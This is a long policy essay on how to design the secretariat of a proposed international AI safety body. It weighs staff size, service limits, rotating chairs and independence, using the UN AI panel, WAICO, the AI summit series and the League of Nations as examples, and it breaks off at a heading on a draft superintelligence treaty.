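# Designing the secretariat of an international AI safety body: size, length of service and leadership

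## What a secretariat does, and which AI bodies exist or are proposed

A secretariat is the standing office of an international body. Its paid staff prepare the meetings where member governments make decisions, keep the records, and carry out those decisions. In late 2026 a group of more than twenty governments, and separately UN Secretary-General António Guterres, called for new international arrangements to oversee advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the strongest existing ones. Any institution that results will need a secretariat, and its founders will have to decide how many people work there, how long they may stay, and whether one person or a rotation of governments is in charge. Each option has defenders who think it helps a body stick to its original job, and the record of existing organisations offers some evidence on whether they are right.

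### The parts of an international body

Most organisations have the same three parts, though the names differ. One is the governing body, an assembly, council or conference that meets rarely and in which member governments take the decisions. International IDEA, which supports democracy and elections, requires its Council to meet at least once a year (*Rules of Procedure*, 2024). The members of IALA, which deals with lighthouses, buoys and other aids to navigation at sea, ordinarily meet in a General Assembly once every three years (*General Regulations and Financial Regulations*, 2025).

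The chair is the government or person that presides over the governing body for a fixed period. The third part is the secretariat, run by an executive head who is usually called the secretary-general, director-general or executive secretary. The executive head works for the organisation, whereas the chair comes from the member governments and returns to them, though outsiders often confuse the two roles. An executive head who serves six years while the chair changes every year will work with six chairs.

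Large organisations have more layers of governance. In a paper on its own reform, the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, 2024) wrote that its institutional governance includes an Assembly, a Council, several regional commissions and a Director General. Other specialist commissions and working groups handle technical matters.

Founders of international bodies tend to write a good deal about the governing body and little about the secretariat. For example, the original constitution of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, says in the copy at the National Library of New Zealand that the secretariat consists of a Director-General and "such staff as may be required". The Executive Board nominated the Director-General, and the General Conference appointed them for six years, with the possibility of another term (UNESCO has since changed the length). The founders left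 the number of staff to whoever wrote the budgets.

Much of a secretariat's work in an ordinary year is clerical. When a member of IALA loses its membership over unpaid fees, the Secretary-General has to tell the Council at its next meeting. In December 2025 the UN Secretariat issued the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025), a note recording the sponsors and voting results for each proposal in one committee that session. Staff also draft the budget, book interpreters, circulate papers in time for delegations to read them, and write the reports published under the organisation's name.

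Some of this work shapes decisions before any government sees them. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed from a list recommended by Secretary-General Guterres. According to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, UNESCO, the UN's office for digital technologies and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Officials had therefore removed more than 98 percent of the names before governments voted. This division of labour is normal and probably the only workable one, but it explains why people argue about who works in the secretariat.

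### Mission drift

Mission drift is a body's lasting move away from its founding purpose, and it takes three forms. Suppose governments set up an agency to test advanced AI systems before companies release them.

- **Widening.** The agency agrees to train officials from member countries, and later to advise on data centres. Testing goes on, as one job among several.
- **Replacement.** Ten years later the training courses fill the building and the last test is a distant memory. The agency is busy, with something else.
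- **Neglect.** The agency takes on nothing new. Companies stop giving it access, the posts for testers stay empty, and the annual report keeps appearing.

Widening can turn into replacement if the newer work attracts more money. Neglect is the hardest of these to spot from outside because the organisation's documents can stay the same.

Organisations may also change their purpose legitimately, and a critic who calls every change drift will end up defending founding texts that the members have outgrown. Telling the two apart takes two steps. The first is to compare the founding purpose with what the staff spend their time and money on now. If they differ, the second is to check whether the governing body, under its own rules for altering the mandate, adopted a text that named the change. If it did, the members changed the mission, wisely or not. If the gap grew through pilot projects and accepted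 gifts, with no vote on the purpose itself, it is drift, even though somebody approved every step.

Budget decisions are harder to classify. Members sometimes leave a purpose in the treaty but vote too little money to pursue it. This counts as neglect because they openly decided on the money but not on the purpose.

The UN panel's mandate could be changed openly or could drift. The UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides that the Assembly may consider whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at its eighty-second session, which opens in 2027. If members rewrite the mandate there, the change will be open. It would be drift if the panel's yearly report on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI gradually came to cover only opportunities, without a vote.

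Governments also use accusations of drift to attack bodies they oppose, so a test for drift shouldn't depend on whether one likes the result. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called it "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Whether or not the UN ought to have such a panel, its members had just approved it openly by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition.

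### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

That resolution of 26 August 2025 established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They produce one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and shorter thematic briefs as needed. Military AI is outside their remit. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. One co-chair is the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

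The panel has no office of its own. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" for it within existing resources, by drawing on staff across the UN system and on the working group that coordinates UN agencies' AI work. The resolution contains nothing else about staff, creates no posts and names no head. It also encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, provided these are public.

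All 40 members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the dates Minkara gives for the UN's information centre in Washington. The resolution has no rule on staggering the terms or on reappointment. Unless the Assembly reappoints some members, what the panel has learned about doing its job will remain mostly with UN officials whose main jobs are elsewhere.

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. It brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and the panel presents its report there. The President of the General Assembly appoints two new co-chairs for each Dialogue, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary at the end. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar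 of Estonia led the first cycle, which reached its main session in Geneva in July 2026. They finished with an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). At the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, their successors have the harder task of negotiating "common understandings" among governments on what international AI governance should cover first. The new co-chairs will not have run the first Dialogue, and they will have the same borrowed staff support as the panel.

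The United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India have each held a high-level AI summit outside the UN. The host government organises each summit, and the agenda has changed from host to host.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be headquartered there. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation open to cooperation for the benefit of all humanity. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Most of the 37 are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United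 States or any member of the European Union.

WAICO is the only new AI body that has a treaty and, on paper, its own secretariat. According to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), who teaches public international law at the University of the Aegean, the agreement creates two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council takes the decisions and elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The agreement doesn't define the chairperson's powers, but Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to do so.

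Decisions need a quorum of two-thirds of the members. The Council aims for consensus and, failing that, decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and if all 20 vote, a decision needs 14 votes (Magliveras puts the figure at 13). However, the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and with three members the quorum is two. Magliveras worries that WAICO could start as little more than a bilateral arrangement.

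The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions, but no further details about it have been published. Magliveras's account gives no term of office for its head, appointment procedure or staff rules. In August 2026 the founders were still settling the leadership, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), found that little was known about how WAICO would work or be funded. Blablová thought that, on the evidence so far, it looked mostly like a grouping of AI projects that China was already running with individual countries.

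One clause, in Article 9, bears directly on drift. WAICO may take money from its members, other governments, companies and individuals, but the Council must approve such gifts, and they may not distort or alter the organisation's purposes. This is a sensible precaution against donors who want to steer the organisation, though it doesn't address drift that begins within the secretariat or among the members.

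WAICO's broad purposes include making AI available to all, expanding cooperation, narrowing the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and addressing AI's risks. Almost any project fits this mandate, so WAICO can hardly drift outside it, but it could neglect some of its purposes. SESEC lists three work priorities for the new organisation: building up members' AI capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN's role. Managing risk, the purpose that matters most for a safety body, isn't a priority in its own right. It is too early to call this neglect, since WAICO has hardly started, but risk management is the area to watch.

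Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, another CEIAS contributor, points out that institutions matter partly because they routinely train officials, coordinate research and build networks, which over time shapes what people accept as best practice. His point applies well beyond China, and secretariats do most of this routine work.

### The proposals of late 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two of the three main calls for something new were made that week.

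Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched the first. According to Anews' summary of their statement, they ask AI companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model, as well as independent audits, and ask governments to agree on common standards and joint reporting of serious incidents. They also propose that UN members work towards an international institution that could set standards, help with verification, and bring countries together when AI systems reach certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Leaders of more than 20 countries backed the text, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and the European Union also signed it.

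Singapore was among the signatories, and on 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said he wanted to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, is a treaty that fixes general principles, sets up institutions and leaves the detailed obligations for later agreements. Balakrishnan also said that the world may need an institution to set common technical standards for AI, and gave the ITU and the IAEA as examples.

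These two models require different kinds of staff. The ITU's standards come largely from meetings of experts sent by governments and companies, so its secretariat needs people who can run a negotiation and edit a draft. The IAEA employs inspectors. An AI institution modelled on the ITU could manage with a small staff of organisers. One that verifies what companies do would need people who can examine a frontier model and recognise when a developer is hiding something, and such people are scarce and expensive. The Norwegian-Finnish statement calls for both standards and verification without indicating which comes first.

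The third call came from Guterres, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. Reports differ on how much he asked for. The Brussels Times reports that he urged governments to establish a multilateral framework by next year, backed by independent and credible oversight. dpa-AFX quotes a much smaller request, that member states "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push.

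The United States has resisted the idea of international AI bodies. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, told a Security Council meeting on 23 September that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The United States did agree to a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, so it objects more to standing institutions than to talks.

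### A divided vote

Two months later, governments split even over a resolution on supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue. On 25 November the UN reported that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, had approved the Russian draft. The vote was 79 to 57, but sources differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, while 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* give 42. The 72news.ru article also quotes Russia's UN mission dating the vote to 24 November.

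Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the draft with Russia, and Brazil, China and India voted for it. The countries that voted against it included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Norway. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative, accused Western states of using tricks to delay important decisions.

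The committee was divided over who gets to shape the existing bodies, and through which process. The 57 were not votes against international oversight of AI, since Norway had led the call for a new institution in September and the EU had signed it. Two of the less predictable positions bear on the office itself. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue. That shortfall is unsurprising, as the founding resolution relied on existing resources and donations. The full Assembly takes up the draft in December.

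### What the founders have left to decide

Only the UN resolution and the WAICO agreement cover leadership, and in both the detail concerns the chair, with governments taking care over which part of the world would preside. On staff, the resolution has only its sentence about existing resources, and the WAICO agreement provides for a Secretariat but, on the published accounts, sets no terms for the people in it. The Norwegian-Finnish statement, Balakrishnan's speech and the Bridgetown call, as the press reported them, cover neither subject. Guterres's phrase about independent oversight comes closest to covering them, since independence depends partly on who hires the overseers and who can dismiss them.

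A future AI safety body has four open choices to make about its secretariat. The first is size. It could employ a handful of people who organise meetings, or hundreds who can do technical work themselves. The second is length of service. Some organisations offer a career until retirement, while others apply a service limit, which caps the total number of years anyone may work for the secretariat. An organisation that applies a service limit to most of its professional staff is known as a non-career organisation.

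Another choice is who leads the body. It can rely on a strong executive head, or governments can keep the lead and rotate it among themselves, sometimes through a troika, in which the previous, current and next chairs share the work. The last choice is where the staff come from. The secretariat can recruit its own staff or take them on secondment, meaning on loan from a government or other employer that often keeps paying their salaries. It can also be a hybrid, with a small permanent team to which each successive host or chair adds its own appointees.

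## The case for a small office led by governments in rotation

People who favour a small secretariat under a rotating chair usually worry first about its staff. Governments set up a body for one purpose and hire people to pursue it, but those people have their own careers and opinions. With enough money, time and authority, the argument goes, they will find work that the founders never asked for. Supporters therefore want the office kept too small to run its own programme, and they want governments to take turns leading it.

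### Why staff might pursue their own aims

Political scientists call this worry the principal-agent problem. Principals, here the member governments, give a task to an agent, here the secretariat, because the agent has time or skills that they lack. The agent's aims differ somewhat from theirs and watching it takes effort, so it has some room to do less than it agreed to, or something different. Principals can limit that room by choosing agents carefully, demanding reports and keeping the power to cut off funding. This is harder than usual in international bodies, because they have dozens of principals who disagree, and staff can often find at least one government that likes what they already wanted to do.

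The theory does not itself specify what the staff want, which Barnett and Finnemore (1999) considered a serious gap in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*. Following the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, they argue that officials draw authority from impersonal, general rules, and that this authority lets them do more than carry out orders. Officials define shared tasks such as "development" and categories such as "refugee", which other people then use. Attachment to rules can also lead officials to put procedure ahead of the mission. Barnett and Finnemore cite studies that found a separate culture and agenda at the World Bank, and accounts of how the UN refugee agency gained autonomy and authority over the years. They add that governments often fail to punish or close bodies that repeatedly produce self-defeating results. *Rules for the World*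 (2004), their later book, develops the argument that authority allows these bodies to expand in ways their founders did not intend.

The secretariat of an AI safety body could shape policy even if the body had no enforcement powers. It would normally draft the working definition of a "serious incident", and whoever drafts that definition decides which events companies have to report.

In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (2026), Qi Liu, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, argues that staff want secure jobs, promotion and a part in work that matters, and that all of these depend on keeping the attention and money of the organisation's most powerful member. Senior officials can't rewrite the mandate, but they can hire different people and give them different tasks. To track this, Liu collected 630,500 job postings published by 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024, and interviewed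 14 staff members. Organisations founded for other purposes moved into climate change or AI only when their most powerful member made the subject a priority. Those that the United States dominates cut back on climate work after Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

These results support half of the case for a small office. Staff do start to widen the work themselves, often before any government has asked, and sometimes they go further than the most powerful member will tolerate. US officials under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump publicly told the International Monetary Fund to return to macroeconomics. But staff mostly widen the work in the direction the most powerful member already prefers. Putting governments in the lead doesn't remove that member's influence, and may strengthen it.

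### How the restraints should work

If staff at the imaginary agency that tests advanced AI wanted to start training officials, they would need spare people, unearmarked money, and a leader who would back the project for several years. All three are harder to find in a small office with a rotating chair.

A staff of ten that prepares two meetings a year has no time to design a course as well. To take on a new activity, the office must either drop an old one, which delegates notice when their papers arrive late, or add posts, which members have to approve. A small staff is also easier to oversee, because a delegate can learn what each of ten people does in one conversation but could not do the same with two thousand.

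Short budgets require a project's supporters to make the case for continuing it. A pilot course with a one-year budget ends unless its supporters return to the members within months and get more money. With several years of flexible money, the same course would continue by default, and it would have time to gain graduates, partner ministries and people on a waiting list, all of whom would protest a proposal to close it.

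Rotation gives leaders less reason to expand the secretariat. An executive head who serves for ten years can build a training centre and take credit for it, but a chair who serves for one year will leave before it opens. The next chair may not support the idea, so ambitious staff can't count on lasting backing. The weakness of rotation is that a new chair knows less than the staff and may end up presenting whatever they draft. The troika partly addresses this because the outgoing chair can explain what members agreed last year and why, so the secretariat is no longer the only source of institutional memory.

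These arrangements do more to keep the body from taking on new subjects than to protect it from neglect. Governments that lose interest in testing AI can deprive a ten-person office of funds in a single budget round. Annual budgets could also strengthen the incentive that Liu describes, since staff would have to please their main funder every year. And a chair can introduce new subjects as easily as an official can.

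### The Oxford Martin memo

The most detailed plan of this kind for AI concerns the summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) set it out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which they wrote for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors, who did not all agree with every recommendation, include Yoshua Bengio and Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's work on Bletchley. They wanted the series to keep its focus on advanced AI, and feared that this focus would drift as rival forums appeared. There was some reason for this fear, as Paris moved from an exclusive focus on safety to one on "action", which CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* (2025) describes as AI adoption.

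The memo compares three formats for a secretariat:

| Format | How it works | Advantages | Costs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light coordination | The host runs the summit, perhaps with a small working group | Cheap; quick to respond to new priorities; leaves the host free | Patchy records; lost knowledge; uneven quality; harder with many members | G7; the G20 with its troika |
| Hybrid | A core team stays on from one summit to the next, while the host shapes the agenda | Some institutional memory; stable operations; can grow as needs grow | Needs continuing money and coordination; may respond more slowly than a host acting alone | The OECD's work for the G20 |
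| Formal secretariat | Permanent staff work independently of any host, with their own funding | Strongest continuity; specialist skills; neutrality; can track promises | Expensive; complex to negotiate; less flexible; the organisation that houses it may gain influence | The OECD for the Global Partnership on AI; the UN and ASEAN secretariats |

According to Velasco and colleagues, a formal secretariat's permanent staff can help a forum resist powerful governments and companies, but the organisation that houses the staff may acquire influence of its own. It may also put off countries that don't belong to it. A secretariat at the OECD, for instance, would start with a problem of trust because China is not a member.

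They chose the hybrid, whose permanent unit would keep the records and maintain continuity. The office could add staff and tasks if the summits grew, while "avoiding the creation of a full-blown bureaucracy". Governments usually sign a treaty first, and the secretariat it creates then organises the meetings, as happened with the UN climate convention. The AI summits came before any institution, and the authors thought participants should find out what sort of office they needed before committing to one.

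A core group of governments would select the hosts. On the memo's criteria, which include AI capability and jurisdiction over leading developers, the group might have 16 members, among them the United States, China and the European Union. Hosting would rotate between regions where feasible. Core members in the region whose turn it was would bid, and the group would decide two years in advance. This would give the future host time to prepare and let it join the planning as part of the troika.

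The troika would then plan together, much as three successive EU presidencies share an 18-month agenda. A committee of the core group would keep a multi-year roadmap and set the agenda for a first track of talks, on governing advanced AI. The host could choose the subjects for a second track, on AI in the public interest, which would be open to many more countries.

The second track is a clever way to handle a host's ambitions, because a government can use it to showcase its start-ups or its farming apps without displacing the original subject. The protection is incomplete, though, because hosts keep final authority over what their summit produces. Most of the protection comes from the roadmap and the committee, and the small size of the office contributes little. Velasco and colleagues seem less worried about ambitious staff than about a summit series that starts afresh with every host.

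### Eighteen months later

In a follow-up published on 15 July 2026, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) repeated the case for two tracks, coordinated agendas and technical meetings between summits. The first memo weighed structure against flexibility at length, while the update calls for "institutional maturity" and a more durable secretariat. The authors credit the series with wider participation and with naming its hosts through 2028, but they found that it still ran on informal structures, agendas that the host sets, and an ad hoc secretariat. They now worry that growing public engagement will come at the expense of work on frontier AI.

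The memo's proposal on hosts has come closest to being carried out. It called for the next three to be named within six months, but this took about thirteen. In February 2026, Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced that Geneva would host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, with the Emirates as a partner for the Geneva summit, according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028* (2026). That partnership involves two hosts, one fewer than a troika.

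But nobody held the vote the memo recommended. In Hindustan Times' *Switzerland expected to host 2027 AI Summit, announcement likely on Thursday* (2026), an Indian official compared the choice of host to reserving a bus seat with a handkerchief. The first country to signal its interest negotiates with the others in line, and the current host plays little part in the choice. France brought in India as co-host for the Paris summit, but India did not repeat the arrangement in Delhi.

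The host government still sets the agenda for the Geneva summit. Switzerland has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). But NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Switzerland also wants to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue on AI. These could include a secretariat.

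Meanwhile Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, has taken on one of the jobs Velasco and colleagues intended for the office. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), it commits to tracking progress on the promises made at past and future summits. This work is useful, but a nonprofit can stop doing it whenever its funders or priorities change.

### A secretariat made up of national institutes

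AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. In 2024, nine countries and the European Union prepared to link theirs in an international network. Before the network first met, in San Francisco that November, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a plan for its structure, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. In it, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted that the network had no secretariat. The British and American institutes were doing a secretariat's work, with help from other parts of the US government.

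Their plan would make this official and add some rotation. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the United Kingdom and the United States at the time, would hold permanent positions in the secretariat, and one to three other core members would join them temporarily. The office would organise meetings, pass on information and give other forums a single point of contact. It would not be an "independent power center", at least early on. Contributions could be voluntary at first, then follow a formula based on factors such as national income if the network became more established. Working groups would do much of the substantive work, and some would have a single project and a fixed end date. An end date is a simple safeguard against drift because a group has to request an extension if it wants to continue.

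Adan and colleagues' plan makes two governments the permanent element, whereas the Oxford plan gives that role to a small team of employees. This keeps the secretariat close to people who test models for a living, which a team of summit organisers would struggle to match. It also gives two countries lasting influence over the agenda, and the network would lose some of its institutional memory if either lost interest. The White House's opposition to global governance of AI makes this a real risk.

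Adan and colleagues also considered housing the whole secretariat in one national institute, placing it inside the OECD or the UN, or rotating it completely as the G7 does. They thought these options might be worth exploring later. They added that the secretariat could start small and still grow, as those of other organisations have. That precedent will worry anyone who wants the office to stay small. The Oxford memo also allows its core team to grow, so neither plan would keep the office small permanently. A founder who wants a lasting limit would have to add one, such as a cap on posts that only a vote of the members can lift.

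### Whether governments will join

The argument that probably counts most with diplomats is that a light body requires less of governments, so more of them may join, including those that matter most. Velasco and colleagues thought that winning and keeping political support would matter more to the AI summits than any design. Governments must give up some autonomy to a formal institution and fund the institution. It also limits a host's freedom to shape the event around national interests, and that freedom helps explain why presidents and prime ministers take part. Their presence gives negotiators leverage to extract promises from companies and other countries. Velasco and colleagues admit that the early successes might owe as much to determined leaders as to the loose format.

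Participation in the AI summits has grown. The British government invited 28 participants to the first day at Bletchley, and the same 28 took part in Seoul. In February 2026, 89 countries and the EU endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The United States was one of them. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) takes the US endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures of global governance. A safety body without the United States would have no members with authority over many of the leading developers, so Washington's apparent preference is a strong practical reason to start with a light structure.

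But the number of signatures also reflects how little the text required. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the declaration lists principles without accountability mechanisms, and that the Delhi summit created no means of enforcing them. A formal institution doesn't always deter governments, either. Many signed WAICO's treaty, though the United States did not. Supporters of a light start hope that members will learn to trust one another and agree to more later, but the summits have so far added members much faster than obligations.

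### Who would do the testing

A coordinating office can't inspect a data centre or test a model. Norway and Finland proposed that an institution convene governments when a system crosses a capability threshold, but someone has to establish that the system has crossed it. An office of ten people who book interpreters and circulate papers would have to trust a company's or a government's claim about that.

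Defenders of the small office reply that national institutes can do the testing. The institutes already employ specialists, and Adan and colleagues note that their links to government suit them to evaluations involving national security. Some companies have given particular institutes access to models before release. Adan and colleagues think companies gave the British and American governments this access largely because they operate in those countries and can be pressured there. An international network lacks that leverage, and spreading sensitive technical details among its members could help others build dangerous systems. Adan and colleagues therefore advised against seeking early access for the network as a whole. If they are right, a large international staff would not get early access either, unless a treaty required companies to grant it.

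The central office would then help the institutes use common methods, so that other countries can interpret each institute's results. At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and a stronger capacity in each country to test AI in local conditions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Those requests fit this model, but his call for independent oversight is harder to reconcile with it.

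The UK AI Security Institute, a national body, is the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The countries at Bletchley commissioned this review of the scientific evidence, and its expert advisory panel has nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). So one government can supply the staff without dictating the conclusions, at least when the job is to review evidence.

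Inspection would be harder under this arrangement. The countries that are home to the leading developers would be examining their own companies, and other countries would have to trust the results, perhaps without seeing them. Adan and colleagues expect governments to hold back findings that touch on national security, and companies to be warier of voluntary testing if the results will be shared abroad. At a minimum, a coordinating office would need a few people who can read a test report and notice what is missing, and the right to ask a second country's institute to repeat the test. The office could still be small, but its member governments would first have to agree to let other countries check their work.

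## The case for a permanent, independent staff

A central hope in the case for a permanent, independent staff is that governments that would never let a rival's officials into their data centres might admit inspectors who work for no government. Supporters accept that a body's own staff can pull it away from its purpose, but they think member governments do so more often and more forcefully. They would hire people who depend on the organisation for their pay, promotion and legal protection, so that no single country can make them ignore what they find. The idea is about a century old and went against orthodox opinion at first.

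### Drummond and the League of Nations

Before 1914 the few international bureaux relied mostly on officials lent temporarily by governments. Sir Maurice Hankey, Britain's Cabinet Secretary, wanted the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, to be staffed the same way. *Internationalism as an Organisational Practice* (Moraes, 2020) describes the plan he drew up in March 1919, while considering an offer to run the League's secretariat. Nine member states would each fill a section with people from their own foreign ministry, led by a Principal Secretary who liaised with that government. The Secretary-General, with a deputy and a small clerical staff, would serve these national secretaries.

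Hankey turned the job down, and Sir Eric Drummond, a 44-year-old Foreign Office official, took it. Drummond divided the secretariat by subject, with separate sections for economics and finance, for legal matters, for treaties and so on. A problem would go first to the people who understood it, whatever their nationality. He took much of this from American and British colleagues, and he still earmarked senior posts by nationality to keep a balance between the main powers. But the people in those posts worked for the League. Drummond explained in 1931 that the alternative would have been "nothing more and nothing less than a permanent conference".

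The League's founding treaty had no rule on staff loyalty, so the League put one in its staff regulations, which forbade officials to seek or accept instructions from any government. In *The independence of the international civil service, 1919-2019*, the former UN official Burley (2019) writes that Drummond also wrote an oath of office and that the UN kept his wording in 1945.

The new staff soon had more to do than prepare meetings. Burley lists the return of prisoners of war, refugee crises, disease control and economic stabilisation, none of which the founders had expected the League to handle. Anyone worried about mission drift can point to this expansion. Drummond's defenders can answer that the problems were urgent and that governments were asking for help. Nine national sections would have struggled to provide that help, but they would also have been less likely to take on so many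 new tasks.

### How the rules are supposed to free staff

The UN's founders wrote Drummond's principles into their own treaty. They had seen Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany put pressure on League officials, UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld (1961) told an Oxford audience in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. Under Article 100 of the *UN Charter*, staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or "any other authority external to the Organization", and governments promise not to try to influence them. In an AI body, the same wording would arguably cover instructions from a company.

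Article 101 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General appoint the staff, under regulations that the General Assembly makes. Efficiency, competence and integrity come first in hiring, and recruiting from as many countries as possible comes second. In 1945 one delegation proposed that each appointment should need the approval of the candidate's own government. Most members rejected this because it would have given governments an indirect way to pressure the Secretary-General.

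Staff also need practical protection to keep such promises. Suppose a ministry lends an engineer to an AI testing agency for two years, and she finds that the largest developer in her own country has hidden some test results. Her report will reach the people who decide on her next job. If she had a contract until retirement, her next job would be with the agency, and she would have less to fear.

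The commission that prepared the UN's opening in 1945 reasoned the same way, concluding that nobody could expect officials on loan "fully to subordinate" their countries' interests while they depended on those countries for their future. Hammarskjöld saw value in having some officials on loan, especially for particular diplomatic or technical tasks, but thought trouble was likely if short-term staff exceeded about a third of the secretariat. He had governments in mind, but an AI specialist on a short contract may worry more about offending the company where she hopes to work next.

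Immunity protects officials from legal action over their official acts. Article 105 of the UN Charter gives UN officials the privileges and immunities they need to do their jobs independently. Without similar immunity, an AI developer could sue an engineer on the body's staff for revealing trade secrets in her report. Immunity would not protect her if she sold those secrets to a competitor.

A common budget breaks the direct link between a government and an employee's salary. Members pay contributions to the organisation, usually set by a formula, and the organisation pays all staff from the pool. A large contributor can still threaten to withhold its share, but it would have to cut the whole organisation's funding to put pressure on one inspector. Defenders of a permanent staff can use this argument to answer Liu's finding that staff tend to follow their organisation's most powerful member.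 If staff do so to protect their jobs, secure contracts and compulsory contributions should weaken that tendency, though senior managers would still worry about the total budget.

### AI bodies that would need such a staff

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early plan for an international AI regulator. Its 11 authors included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One of the four institutions it described was an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and possibly monitor compliance, for example through audits, evaluations and licences. Ho and colleagues expected monitoring to be very difficult across major geopolitical divides, and left open whether the organisation would do it independently or with industry groups.

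The 2023 plan offered as models three existing bodies that need different kinds of staff. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise aviation. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, relies heavily on experts from its member countries to review one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends its own inspectors. Founders who adopted the plan would still have to decide which model to follow.

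Støre's comparison points to the last of these. He and Stubb acted after people at AI companies voiced concern about increasingly capable systems, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But IAEA-style inspectors need consent from the countries they visit, and Hindustan Times reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

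Some developers have asked for an international body. OpenAI wants one that would make it possible to slow frontier development when needed, and Anthropic made a similar call a week earlier, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Companies that have asked for such a body may find it harder to turn its inspectors away, though their governments still could.

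### The draft treaty for a superintelligence agency

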